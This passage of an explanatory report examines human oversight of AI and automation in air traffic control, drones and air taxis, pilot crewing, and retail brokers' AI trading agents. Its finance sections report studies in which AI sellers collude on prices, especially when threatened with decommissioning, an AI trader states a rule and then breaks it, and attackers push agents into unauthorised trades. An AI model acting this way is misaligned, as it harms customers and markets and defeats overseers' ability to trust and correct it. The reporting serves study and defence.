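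A month later, the FAA was considering another way to allow these flights. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported exploring alternatives to the exemptions, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026). One alternative is a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft. The FAA would then judge the equipment as well as the pilot's training, much as EASA intends to do with smart cockpits.

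### When both pilots miss the problem

A second pilot is useful only if they understand what the aircraft is doing. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The first officer at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the other first officer did not recognise what was happening. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but could not work out the problem in time either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the fault began, killing all 228 people on board.

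Supporters of reduced crews can fairly point out that two pilots at the controls did not prevent this accident. But the accident also shows the risk of relying on a colleague who is resting. The captain returned far sooner than a pilot recovering from sleep inertia could under the proposed procedures, and he still had too little time to make sense of the instruments.

On 6 July 2013, three pilots were in the cockpit of Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in clear weather. Without realising it, the pilot flying had put the automation into a mode in which the auto-throttle no longer controlled speed. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target before anyone tried to abandon the landing. The aircraft struck a sea wall and three passengers died. American investigators blamed the crew's poor monitoring, but also the complexity of the automation and an airline policy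 that gave pilots few chances to fly by hand.

Experiments suggest that different skills fade at different rates. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, turning off more and more of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A pilot needs these skills when the automation stops working, and a colleague can help with them.

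Hand-flying skills also decline without practice. In a 2016 study, Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach manually. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Manufacturers want to start reducing crews on long-haul flights.

Regulators responded to these and other accidents mainly with more simulator training. Congress had ordered the FAA's 2013 rule on monitoring after a regional airliner stalled and crashed near Buffalo in 2009. The rule also requires pilots to practise full stalls, recovery from extreme attitudes and flying by hand without reliable airspeed. European airlines have had to provide similar training since 2016. In 2022 the FAA advised airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to fly manually.

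This training deals directly with what went wrong on Flight 447, but a pilot who expects a stall in the simulator faces a somewhat different task from one surprised by a stall in flight. In an earlier experiment, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies either as they appear in training or without warning. The pilots handled the expected emergencies well but responded more slowly and less consistently to the unexpected ones. Airlines could make the exercises less predictable at little cost, though pilots may be reluctant to accept surprises in a session that could affect their licence.

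### The unions' case and the manufacturers'

Pilots' unions are campaigning to keep two pilots in the cockpit at every stage of every flight. They also have an obvious interest in protecting pilots' jobs, and some campaigners cite both safety and jobs. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which supports the campaign, calls reduced crewing "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in *Safety Starts With 2* and warns that cabin crew and air traffic controllers could be next.

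That interest is a reason to check the unions' claims, and the evidence supports their central one. Researchers working for EASA, which had been planning to permit reduced crews, found the same gaps in detection and cross-checking that pilots had been complaining about. However, the unions' call for two pilots on "every flight, every stage" goes further than the evidence. Such a rule would exclude even a system that had been shown to be safer, and nothing in EASA's study supports that.

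History supports the manufacturers' case. Airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and many pilots opposed removing that job. A US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people could fly the new generation of jets safely, and accident rates kept falling as two-person cockpits became standard. Automation has also improved. In 2023 Airbus reported tests of an A350 that could choose a diversion airport and land there by itself if its crew became incapacitated. Several pilots in the A350 experiment said the hydraulic failure was manageable only because the automation kept working, and one thought it would have been "really hard" in an older Airbus.

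Still, after the flight engineer was removed, two pilots remained who could check each other. With only one pilot, the only check on that pilot would be the automation, which also needs checking. A system that can land an aircraft after a pilot collapses would make two-pilot flights safer too, so airlines could benefit from it without giving up a pilot. If manufacturers fitted such systems to two-pilot airliners first, regulators could collect years of evidence on how often they work and how often a second pilot still catches something they miss.

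## Overseeing AI in air traffic control and aircraft without pilots

Airlines must keep two pilots on board for now, but elsewhere in aviation the human role is already changing. In autumn 2026 the FAA gave the SMART software to its traffic planners, who are in the loop. The agency is also finishing a rule that would let one person on the ground supervise many drones. That person would be on the loop and might have only seconds to notice that one aircraft out of twenty needs help.

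### What SMART does

Two groups manage US air traffic. Controllers talk to pilots and keep aircraft apart minute by minute. Traffic managers work hours ahead, estimating how many flights an airport or a stretch of airspace can handle and delaying or rerouting some if there will be too many. SMART's users are the traffic managers, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*.

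Airlines and the FAA often plan with different data, so they may not discover a conflict until a flight is taxiing or in the air, according to *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a summary the FAA wrote before the SMART system launched. The system combines about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, into one shared view. It predicts where traffic will build up, recommends routes and departure times, and updates its forecasts during the day.

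Suppose storms are likely to close half the routes out of Washington at 5 p.m. SMART might calculate at noon that 40 flights will need routes with room for only 25, and recommend that some leave early or fly around the storms. An experienced traffic manager could reach the same answer without SMART, but probably later, with fewer options left.

The FAA awarded the 12-year, $875 million contract to Air Space Intelligence. The agency began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November. It said that day that the 180 reroutes had saved an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026).

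That adds up to about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons in 50 days. The 180 rerouted flights averaged fewer than four a day, in a region whose three main airports handle roughly 2,000 take-offs and landings daily. The figures show that traffic managers accepted some useful advice. Judging the system would also require knowing how often they rejected its advice, how often the advice was wrong, and how many of those flights they would have rerouted anyway.

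### Who decides, and what a separate system means

SMART's recommendations go to operations experts, who consider whether to pass them along, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The software does not manage aircraft in flight. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers are in charge.

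The FAA also says that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This is a real safeguard because a faulty recommendation cannot become an instruction to a pilot unless a person acts on it. If SMART fails, controllers should still have their radar and radios. The FAA could also switch SMART off and rely on the older planning tools, which still run alongside it.

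But advice can affect traffic even if the two systems aren't connected. If SMART underestimates a storm and a traffic manager accepts its plan, too many aircraft may arrive in one controller's airspace an hour later. That controller has full authority over the aircraft but had no part in accepting the plan, and may not know that software suggested it. Oversight therefore depends mostly on the traffic manager, even though officials talk mainly about controllers.

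The traffic manager's role would fit Level 1 (assistance) on EASA's scale, so the main risk is automation bias. SMART may make a wrong recommendation harder to spot because it brings all the data together. A traffic manager who checks a recommendation against SMART's display relies on the same data that produced it, so a stale weather feed could make both wrong in the same way. Checking against a separate weather display would be safer.

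The FAA is also using SMART for more tasks. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in November that a "space data integrator" within SMART had helped the agency monitor a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). The FAA used it to track the flight in real time, which leaves people less time to check the output than planning does. Unlike MCAS, SMART doesn't control aircraft directly, but the FAA should still reassess it before each new use.

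### What lawmakers asked for

Days before the launch, Duffy promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Some members of Congress were already uneasy. Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia felt somewhat reassured after talking to Bedford. A week later, Beyer helped lead a letter asking the FAA to pause SMART.

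More than two dozen lawmakers signed that letter, according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026). In the text, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, they said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. They asked whether the FAA had completed its usual safety risk assessment, consulted the controllers' union (the National Air Traffic Controllers Association), and met any duty to bargain with staff.

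The lawmakers also asked whether the government had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI. White House guidance puts traffic control systems in that class and requires agencies to test them before use, assess their effects with an independent review, and train operators. The guidance generally applies where an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects safety. If traffic managers accept nearly everything SMART recommends, its output meets that test, even though the FAA could argue that it only advises. The classification should therefore depend on how managers use the system, which is one reason to record which recommendations they accept and reject.

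On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. They worried that it could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026). Hallucination is mainly a problem with AI that generates text, and Duffy had said the department's tools differed from advanced general-purpose models. A forecasting model can still make wrong predictions with high confidence, for example in weather unlike any in its training data. A GAO review could check for such errors better than an exchange of letters, because the GAO has a legal right to agency records.

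The lawmakers had understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART around Washington for 90 days before using it more widely. That period would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded the system after 50 days. The shorter trial included little or no winter weather, and the benefits the FAA has published concern time and fuel, not safety. The agency may still have had good reasons to shorten the trial.

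Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, wrote to the FAA again on 24 November. They said they had still not received "any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated SMART before the expansion. They asked which data the FAA had used and how air traffic control would keep working if SMART had an outage. They also cited reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. These remain allegations, but they matter for oversight because FAA employees are the people best placed to notice a fault.

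The letter set a deadline of 30 November. The FAA declined to comment to Reuters and said it would answer the lawmakers directly. That reply may satisfy Congress, but passengers and outside researchers could not use it to judge the evidence unless somebody published it.

### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after SMART went nationwide, the FAA stopped departures at every US airport. In *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA said the technical problem occurred at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and that it acted out of caution. Communications had failed at several en-route centres. The stop lasted more than four hours, and the lawmakers estimated in their letter that it led to flight cancellations for 1.5 million passengers.

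*FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that officials blamed ageing equipment for the ground stop. The FAA ruled out SMART because the failure was in telecommunications and SMART does not feed the control system. This explanation is plausible, and the timing alone is weak evidence against it. However, the FAA chose and runs SMART and was under pressure over its launch, so an independent finding would be more convincing.

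The incident also shows why the lawmakers asked about outages. When something fails on the ground, people can usually keep aircraft safe by not letting them take off, which costs money but can continue for hours. If airlines come to rely on SMART to fit more flights into the same airspace, its failure could leave traffic managers with a schedule too tight to run by hand. They would then need a plan for cutting traffic quickly, and practice in using it.

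### Drones beyond their operators' sight

The FAA is changing the human role in drone flights through regulation. Under its present rules for small commercial drones, a pilot must normally keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time. Companies need individual approval to exceed these limits. Delivery firms such as Wing and Zipline already use one pilot for several drones under these approvals.

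In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule that would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds to fly routinely beyond visual line of sight, generally below 400 feet. It would cover deliveries, farm work, surveying and similar jobs, but not carrying passengers. Badgi (2026) argues in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the rule could transform logistics, emergency response and infrastructure inspection.

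The rule is not yet final, so the final text may differ from the proposal. The White House office that reviews regulations has had it since 10 July 2026, and the FAA missed Congress's deadline on 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

As proposed, Part 108 would replace the individual pilot with a company and two kinds of staff. An *operations supervisor` would be responsible for the whole operation, while *flight coordinators* would watch the flights and intervene when necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate. The drones would largely fly themselves, so a coordinator would typically tell a drone to land or return rather than steer it. A company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 delivery drones in the air at once.

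The proposal would let the ratio of drones to coordinators vary with the drone's design and the company's procedures. This makes sense, because a drone that can avoid obstacles and land by itself needs less attention than one that can't. But this flexibility also gives the company a financial reason to be optimistic about how many drones its staff can handle.

The most heated dispute is over which aircraft must give way. In some circumstances, the proposal would give drones priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal.

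The dispute also affects what a coordinator can do. A coordinator 20 miles away can't see the sky around the drone directly, so if a small plane does not broadcast its position and the drone has no sensor that can detect it, the coordinator won't know the plane is there. Adding more coordinators would not help. Giving the drone priority does little to prevent a collision, though it settles who was at fault afterward.

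### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Researchers call the maximum number of robots one person can supervise *fan-out*. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich calculated it by dividing the time a robot can safely work unattended by the time a person needs to deal with it, then adding one for the robot the person is already handling. If each drone can fly for 10 minutes between problems and each problem takes 30 seconds to handle, one person can supervise at most 20 + 1 = 21 drones.

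That calculation assumes that the person never pauses and that no two drones need help at the same time. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain tested a more realistic case with 42 US Navy personnel, who redirected simulated missiles that flew themselves to new targets while doing other tasks. Participants coped with 8 or 12 missiles, but with 16 their performance and awareness of the situation became significantly worse. The researchers noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers who handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

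Their results also suggested that performance falls once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. This would reduce the limit in the example above from 21 drones to 14.

The number of drones one person can oversee falls much faster when the drones have to be handled by hand. In 2005, Dixon, Wickens and Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated military drones while searching for targets and watching for faults. The pilots did better when an autopilot or spoken alerts took over part of the work. A ratio of drones to operators therefore means little without a description of what the automation does.

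Giving people less to do does not solve the problem either. In a 2013 experiment, Cummings and colleagues had participants supervise several simulated vehicles for four hours, with only one task every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time on average. Some of the best performers were also often distracted, but they checked back regularly. A company could reasonably build in such checks, along with breaks and other useful work, instead of expecting someone to watch a quiet screen continuously.

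These were simulations, mostly of military tasks with older technology, so they do not establish a safe number of delivery drones per operator. They do suggest that regulators should ask how operators cope when many drones need help at once, rather than on an average day, because drones in the same area share the same weather, software and phone network. If a sudden storm affects all 14 drones and the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the last one waits six and a half minutes. At 60 miles an hour, it would travel six and a half miles in that time.

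The drones must therefore be able to reach safety without a person. A coordinator is more useful for stopping new launches, ordering the whole fleet to land or spotting a pattern that no single drone can detect. A company could test this by simulating a shared failure without warning, at the highest ratio of drones to coordinators it wants to use. It would then measure how long the last drone waits for a coordinator.

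### Air taxis without a pilot on board

Pilotless passenger aircraft raise the same problem with more at stake. China has gone furthest in allowing them. In October 2023, its aviation authority certified EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft that has no pilot and flies planned routes while a ground control centre monitors it. In March 2025, the authority allowed two companies to carry paying passengers in the aircraft.

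In the United States, Boeing's subsidiary Wisk is developing a four-seat air taxi that would fly itself from the start. It plans to have one supervisor on the ground oversee up to three aircraft. Wisk first flew its current model in December 2025 and has aimed to begin service around 2030. Its rivals Joby and Archer plan to start with a pilot on board, which fits the FAA's existing rules better. The agency's October 2024 rule on this kind of aircraft deals largely with training and certifying pilots.

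One supervisor for three aircraft is a cautious ratio compared with delivery drones, but if one aircraft has an emergency, the supervisor will probably give it full attention, leaving nobody watching the other two and their passengers. A spare supervisor could take over those two, but would first have to learn where they were and what they were doing. Eding Yi, writing for the World Economic Forum, argues that formal rules should govern such a handover and that the system should record it.

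Yi also describes an air taxi that meets a thunderstorm over a city while its communications are failing and another aircraft is entering its route. A remote supervisor may have the legal authority to choose a new route but no working link to send it over. The aircraft then has to decide for itself. Yi proposes that regulators specify in advance which decisions the aircraft may make alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency, subject to later review.

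This is a sensible way to divide the work, but engineers and regulators would still have to decide, months or years before the flight, which option the aircraft should take when every option carries a risk. For the passengers, those decisions may matter more than who is on duty that day.

### SMART and a drone fleet against the four questions

The four questions show how the two kinds of work differ. The drone column assumes one coordinator with 14 delivery drones, under Part 108 as the FAA proposed it.

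| Question | Traffic manager using SMART | Coordinator of 14 drones |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Plenty of data, but needs a source outside SMART to check it | A map and alerts, but possibly no sign of aircraft that don't broadcast |
| **Time** | Often hours, because most decisions come before departure | Enough for one problem; too little for a collision risk or a shared failure |
| **Skill** | Experienced planners, but reportedly little notice of the new tool | Company training, with no pilot's certificate required |
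| **Authority** | Free to reject advice, if managers and colleagues accept this in practice | Can order a landing or return, but only while the link works |

SMART does best on the time it gives staff to review recommendations, which makes its weaknesses easier to fix. The FAA could train traffic managers with recommendations that contain planted errors, and have them plan some busy days without the software to keep their planning skills. It could also protect anyone who rejects a recommendation in good faith. The October letter asked whether staff could still override a recommendation after their facility's leadership had accepted it. If they can't, the person who first spots an error may be unable to correct it.

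Lack of time is the biggest weakness in a drone coordinator's oversight, and training can't do much about it. A regulator would do more by limiting the number of drones per coordinator until a company had shown that its drones can land safely when no coordinator responds.

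## Supervising live trading and customers' AI agents

Tests and order limits catch mistakes that somebody foresaw. To catch others, such as a model that keeps buying the wrong shares in ordinary amounts, a firm depends on people who watch the algorithm while it trades. European rules specify who those people are and how soon they must get an alert. American rules leave more of this to the firm. Since spring 2026, some American brokers have let customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, and the only person watching such an agent may be the customer.

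### Who has to watch in Europe

Under Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6, a firm must monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients' trading, while it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and the firm's risk managers or a separate control team must do this monitoring. The risk managers or control team must be able to challenge the trader and must not report to them. A firm may hire an outside company for this second role.

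Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them. Staff must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures.

Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an alert at the legal limit of five seconds would have appeared when they stood at roughly $12.5 million. After 45 minutes they had reached more than $6.6 billion. An alert would have been useful if someone had acted on it, but neither Knight's staff nor Citigroup's duty desk acted on the warnings they received.

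Article 3 requires firms to employ enough people with the skills to manage their algorithms. Risk and compliance staff must have the knowledge to follow up an alert and the authority to challenge traders when an algorithm disrupts the market. Compliance staff at some firms in the FCA's 2025 review did not meet this standard.

### Who has to qualify in the United States

According to FINRA's (2025) oversight report for 2026, Rule 3110 requires each US broker-dealer to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and tailored to its business. The Market Access Rule adds that surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. US rules for broker-dealers set no five-second deadline and do not require a second watcher.

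Since 2017, FINRA has required a broker-dealer's employees to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithmic trading strategy for shares, or if they supervise or direct that work from day to day. They take the same qualifying exam as people who trade by hand. The rule does not cover every programmer on a project, but it gives FINRA at least one identifiable person who should know both what the strategy is meant to do and how the code does it.

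The exam tests whether designers know the market's rules, not whether their software works. Registration also applies only to people who work for a broker-dealer, so an engineer at an AI company whose model chooses shares for thousands of retail customers does not have to register under this rule, and neither do the customers.

### How a customer's agent gets into an account

Robinhood launched its agent service on 27 May for shares only (Robinhood, 2026). *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that customers had opened more than 150,000 agent accounts by September, about twice as many as in early July.

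The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer copies a link into an AI application such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, logs in to Robinhood to approve the connection, and opens a dedicated account for the agent. The agent can then read the account numbers, holdings, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the dedicated one.

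That restriction is the strongest control Robinhood offers, because it works whatever the agent has read or decided. A customer who puts $500 in the account and lets the agent buy ordinary shares can lose at most $500. The limit may be weaker for other products. Finder reports that agents can now also trade options and crypto, and Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the customer invested.

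Approvals are a less certain safeguard. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says customers can review each trade before it goes through, with approvals on by default. According to Finder, that default applies to the agents customers build inside Robinhood's own app. With an outside agent, whether customers see a trade first seems to depend on their instructions to the agent. Unlike a hard block, the safeguard would then rely on the agent following those instructions.

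How well a customer can supervise also depends on the task. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a share every time it falls 2% or more in a day, which anyone can check against the activity log. Another is to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain from news and industry reports. The customer can see in the log what the agent bought, but would have to repeat much of the research to judge whether it chose well.

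Robinhood advertises the service with the words "You stay in control", but its disclosures on the same page say the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. They also say it does not guarantee the agents' output and is not responsible for losses from their decisions. Once the customer's data reaches the AI provider, the provider's terms govern it.

### One bad trade and three parties

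Suppose an AI agent reads a hoax about a company and sells a customer's whole holding just before the price recovers. The broker supplied the account, but it received a valid order from an authorised user. The AI developer supplied a general-purpose model and may not have known that anyone was using it to trade. The customer gave permission for trades in general and learned about this one from a notification.

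Robinhood's terms put the loss on the customer, but they cannot remove the broker's legal duties, because US securities law voids any contract term that waives them. It is harder to determine which duties the broker has. Regulation Best Interest requires a US broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade. If an outside agent picked the shares, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing.

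That argument weakens as the broker does more to package the agent for customers. Robinhood now lets customers choose a model and set up an agent within its app, and says the agent comes ready to scan the market and trade. A customer could reasonably see such an agent as Robinhood's product, even if another company trained the model.

### What lawmakers asked the SEC

On 23 June 2026, members of the House Financial Services Committee led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman sent SEC Chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about these arrangements. The published letter has seven names (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). Some reports give eight, probably because the press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), also lists Representative Brittany Pettersen.

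| Questions | What the lawmakers wanted to know |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Whether the SEC had consulted the brokers and AI companies, and whether it had formally approved the services or given them legal relief or guidance |
| 3, 5 | Which safeguards it requires or recommends, such as limits on funding, positions and order size, trade approvals, logs and a process for disputes |
| 4, 7 | What liability AI developers have, and when a developer or an agent must register as a broker or adviser |
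| 6 | Whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties |
| 8 | Whether agents, or the people behind them, must act in the customer's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records |
| 9 | Whether the SEC had analysed how well particular models can comply with securities law |
| 10 | Which rules govern the customer data that AI developers receive |
| 11, 12 | Whether it had studied herding, and agents that act on false, outdated or planted information |
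| 13 | Whether its legal powers are sufficient or Congress needs to act |

Question 6 matters most for oversight. If the broker's duties stay the same, Robinhood has to supervise agent accounts about as closely as any others, whatever its disclosures say about the agents. If the duties shrink, more of the supervision falls to the customer, and Robinhood warns that this may be difficult to do in real time. Question 5 is the easiest to act on, because a broker could build every safeguard it lists without understanding how the model works.

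The lawmakers also urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on brokers' use of predictive analytics, which it had withdrawn in 2025. They asked for written answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published any by early December. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC's examination priorities for the coming year, announced in October, cover fee conflicts, complex products and threats from advanced AI. These priorities set out what inspectors will look at, but do not decide who is responsible for a customer's agent.

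### Atkins's case against rules for particular technologies

Atkins had given his general view in a May 2026 speech to a technology conference, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use those tools. He was speaking for himself, not for the whole Commission.

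He gave several reasons for not writing rules about particular models. He sees AI as the latest in a line of tools, including the telegraph and the ticker tape, that each seemed at the time to need a new system of safeguards. He thinks rules that made today's technology the standard would become outdated. He also thinks regulators should referee the market without choosing the winners. In his view, a hostile regulator drives new businesses abroad, where Americans can still lose money with them, and he cited the collapse of FTX, an offshore crypto exchange. He acknowledged that opaque models make decisions harder to trace and that errors could spread quickly if many firms used the same tools.

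The principle works well for a bank that runs its own algorithm, but it is much less clear for a customer's agent because Atkins did not say who "deploys" it. It could be the customer who switches it on, the broker who built the connection, or the developer who runs the model on its own computers.

Atkins's objection also doesn't apply to most of what the lawmakers suggested. A cap on order size or a requirement to keep logs would apply equally to an AI agent, a simple script and whatever replaces them. His own example supports such rules. He praised the SEC for giving electronic trading systems room to develop in the 1990s, but the SEC ended that period by writing a new regulation for them. He and the lawmakers may disagree mainly about timing, and waiting is riskier when the number of accounts doubles in a few months.

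### What FINRA recommends, and what binds

FINRA's report for 2026 was its first to include a section on AI agents. It warned that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or reason in so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, how to track and restrict its actions, and where to put a person in the loop. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, added that firms were beginning to explore agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades.

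None of this created a new obligation, as both documents state. The existing rules on supervision, record-keeping and fair dealing bind firms that use AI just as they bind any other firm. An examiner can therefore ask a broker how it supervises an agent, but cannot penalise the broker merely for ignoring one of FINRA's suggestions.

A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, double the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA's report for 2027, published in December 2026, suggests more specific practices, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. Robinhood's customers connect their agents so that the agents can trade. FINRA appears to have had firms' own agents in mind, but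 it is odd for a broker to keep its own agents away from trading systems while letting customers' agents in.

Bank regulators offer less help, because their new guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, does not cover AI agents. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on AI traders.

### Do AI traders move together?

AI agents herd less than people, in the economists' sense of ignoring their own information and copying others. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory experiments on investment decisions, using language models instead of people. The models relied mostly on their private information and paid less attention to market trends, which could mean fewer bubbles. But the researchers could lead them to herd by explicitly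 telling them to maximise profit, as many customers presumably will.

Agents can also trade in the same direction without copying each other, if they use similar models and read the same news. Wang and Saxena gave three 2026 models a shareholding and then showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything, and they did so again when shown the fake press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

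The researchers then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because all the sell orders arrived at nearly the same time. Another test simulated a price fall like that of the 2010 flash crash, without fake news. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model removed both effects.

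The figure of 400 means little outside the simulation, because the effect depends on the agents' share of trading. Robinhood's agent accounts are probably too small to move a large company's share price. They could more plausibly move the price of a thinly traded stock that many agents have found through similar searches.

These results fit with Hansen and Lee's. A model may avoid following the crowd but still accept whatever information it is given. Ren and colleagues describe another experiment in which models largely copied the analyst rating in a report, even when the researchers had made it up.

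### Do they collude or break rules?

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI sellers and five AI buyers trading metal over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to the sellers and $100 to the buyers, so the competitive price was $90. Sellers who could message each other tried to coordinate more often and asked for higher prices. However, the average sale price rose only from $87.71 to $90.52, a difference within the margin of error.

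A threat from a chief executive had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a message from the executive threatening to decommission sellers that did not maintain healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. Without that threat, an AI overseer that read the sellers' messages, along with a warning that colluders would lose their licence, brought the price down to $86.24. With both the chief executive's threat and the overseer, the price was $96.16, so the overseer made almost no difference.

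The models in this experiment are now old, and the market was tiny. High prices alone are also weak evidence of collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that markets of AI traders settle at the competitive price less reliably than human ones, so a supervisor could mistake poor trading for collusion. In this case the clearest evidence was the chief executive's message. A compliance officer who read the agents' instructions would have found the problem before the first trade.

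Reading an agent's explanations is less useful. *ReguSim* (2026), a simulation of financial compliance, separates what an AI trader says about a rule from the order it tries to place. A trader can correctly describe a ban on reselling certain shares and then sell them anyway. AI monitors may repeat a convincing explanation and overlook the breach. The best AI monitor did worse than a conventional detection program given the same evidence.

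### What a supervisor could have seen

Overseers who check trades one at a time can miss a pattern that develops across several agents. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) argues that overseers need to connect agents' messages, their requests and the state of the market over time. No single person in the retail arrangement has all of this information.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented case. On day 1, an agent reads a headline altered to report that analysts have upgraded Nvidia, and it stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. Over the next four days, it acts on that belief by buying 3,000 shares in two purchases. When a loss prompts a review on day 9, the headline is long gone from the customer's screen, and the agent mentions only the upgrade in its explanation. The table compares this case with the experiments, assuming that the agents belonged to a broker's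 retail customers.

| What went wrong | What the customer sees | What the broker could see | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents sell on one fake headline | A single sale after bad news | Many agent accounts selling the same share at once | Sales through other brokers |
| Sellers push up prices together | Their own agent's offers | Offers that move in step | The instructions and messages behind them |
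| An agent cites a rule and breaks it | A convincing explanation | The order itself | Little, if the broker checks the order against the rule |
| An agent acts on a false stored belief | Ordinary purchases | Ordinary purchases | The agent's memory and the original headline |

The broker is usually better placed than the customer to spot when many agent accounts are selling the same share, and fairly simple software could do it. Article 16 arguably requires a European broker to watch for this, since it covers clients' algorithmic trading under the firm's trading code.

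The false belief is harder to find, because the evidence is with the AI provider or on the customer's computer. Ren and colleagues found no study that had recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision, including the inputs, the model version and any human approval. Running the agent again may not help. In one experiment they describe, the most advanced models repeated their decision on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time.

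When nobody can find the cause of a problem in time, limits outside the model are a better safeguard than explanations. Ren and colleagues report a test in which attackers tried to get a financial agent to carry out 36 unauthorised actions. An agent with direct access accepted all 36, and one with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. In a third design, the agent could only propose a trade, and separate software checked it against the customer's permissions. That design accepted none of the 36 and still approved all eight legitimate requests. A retail broker could offer the same protection by letting customers list the shares an agent may trade and cap its spending on each order. The broker would then reject any order outside those limits.

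## Stopping trading when it goes wrong

Sometimes order limits and attentive staff both fail, and trading has to stop. A firm can cancel its own orders, an exchange can cut the firm off, and automatic rules can pause one stock or the whole market. People decide when to use a kill switch, but most market halts start automatically. For those halts, people set the threshold beforehand, use the pause and decide how to restart trading.

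### Kill switches

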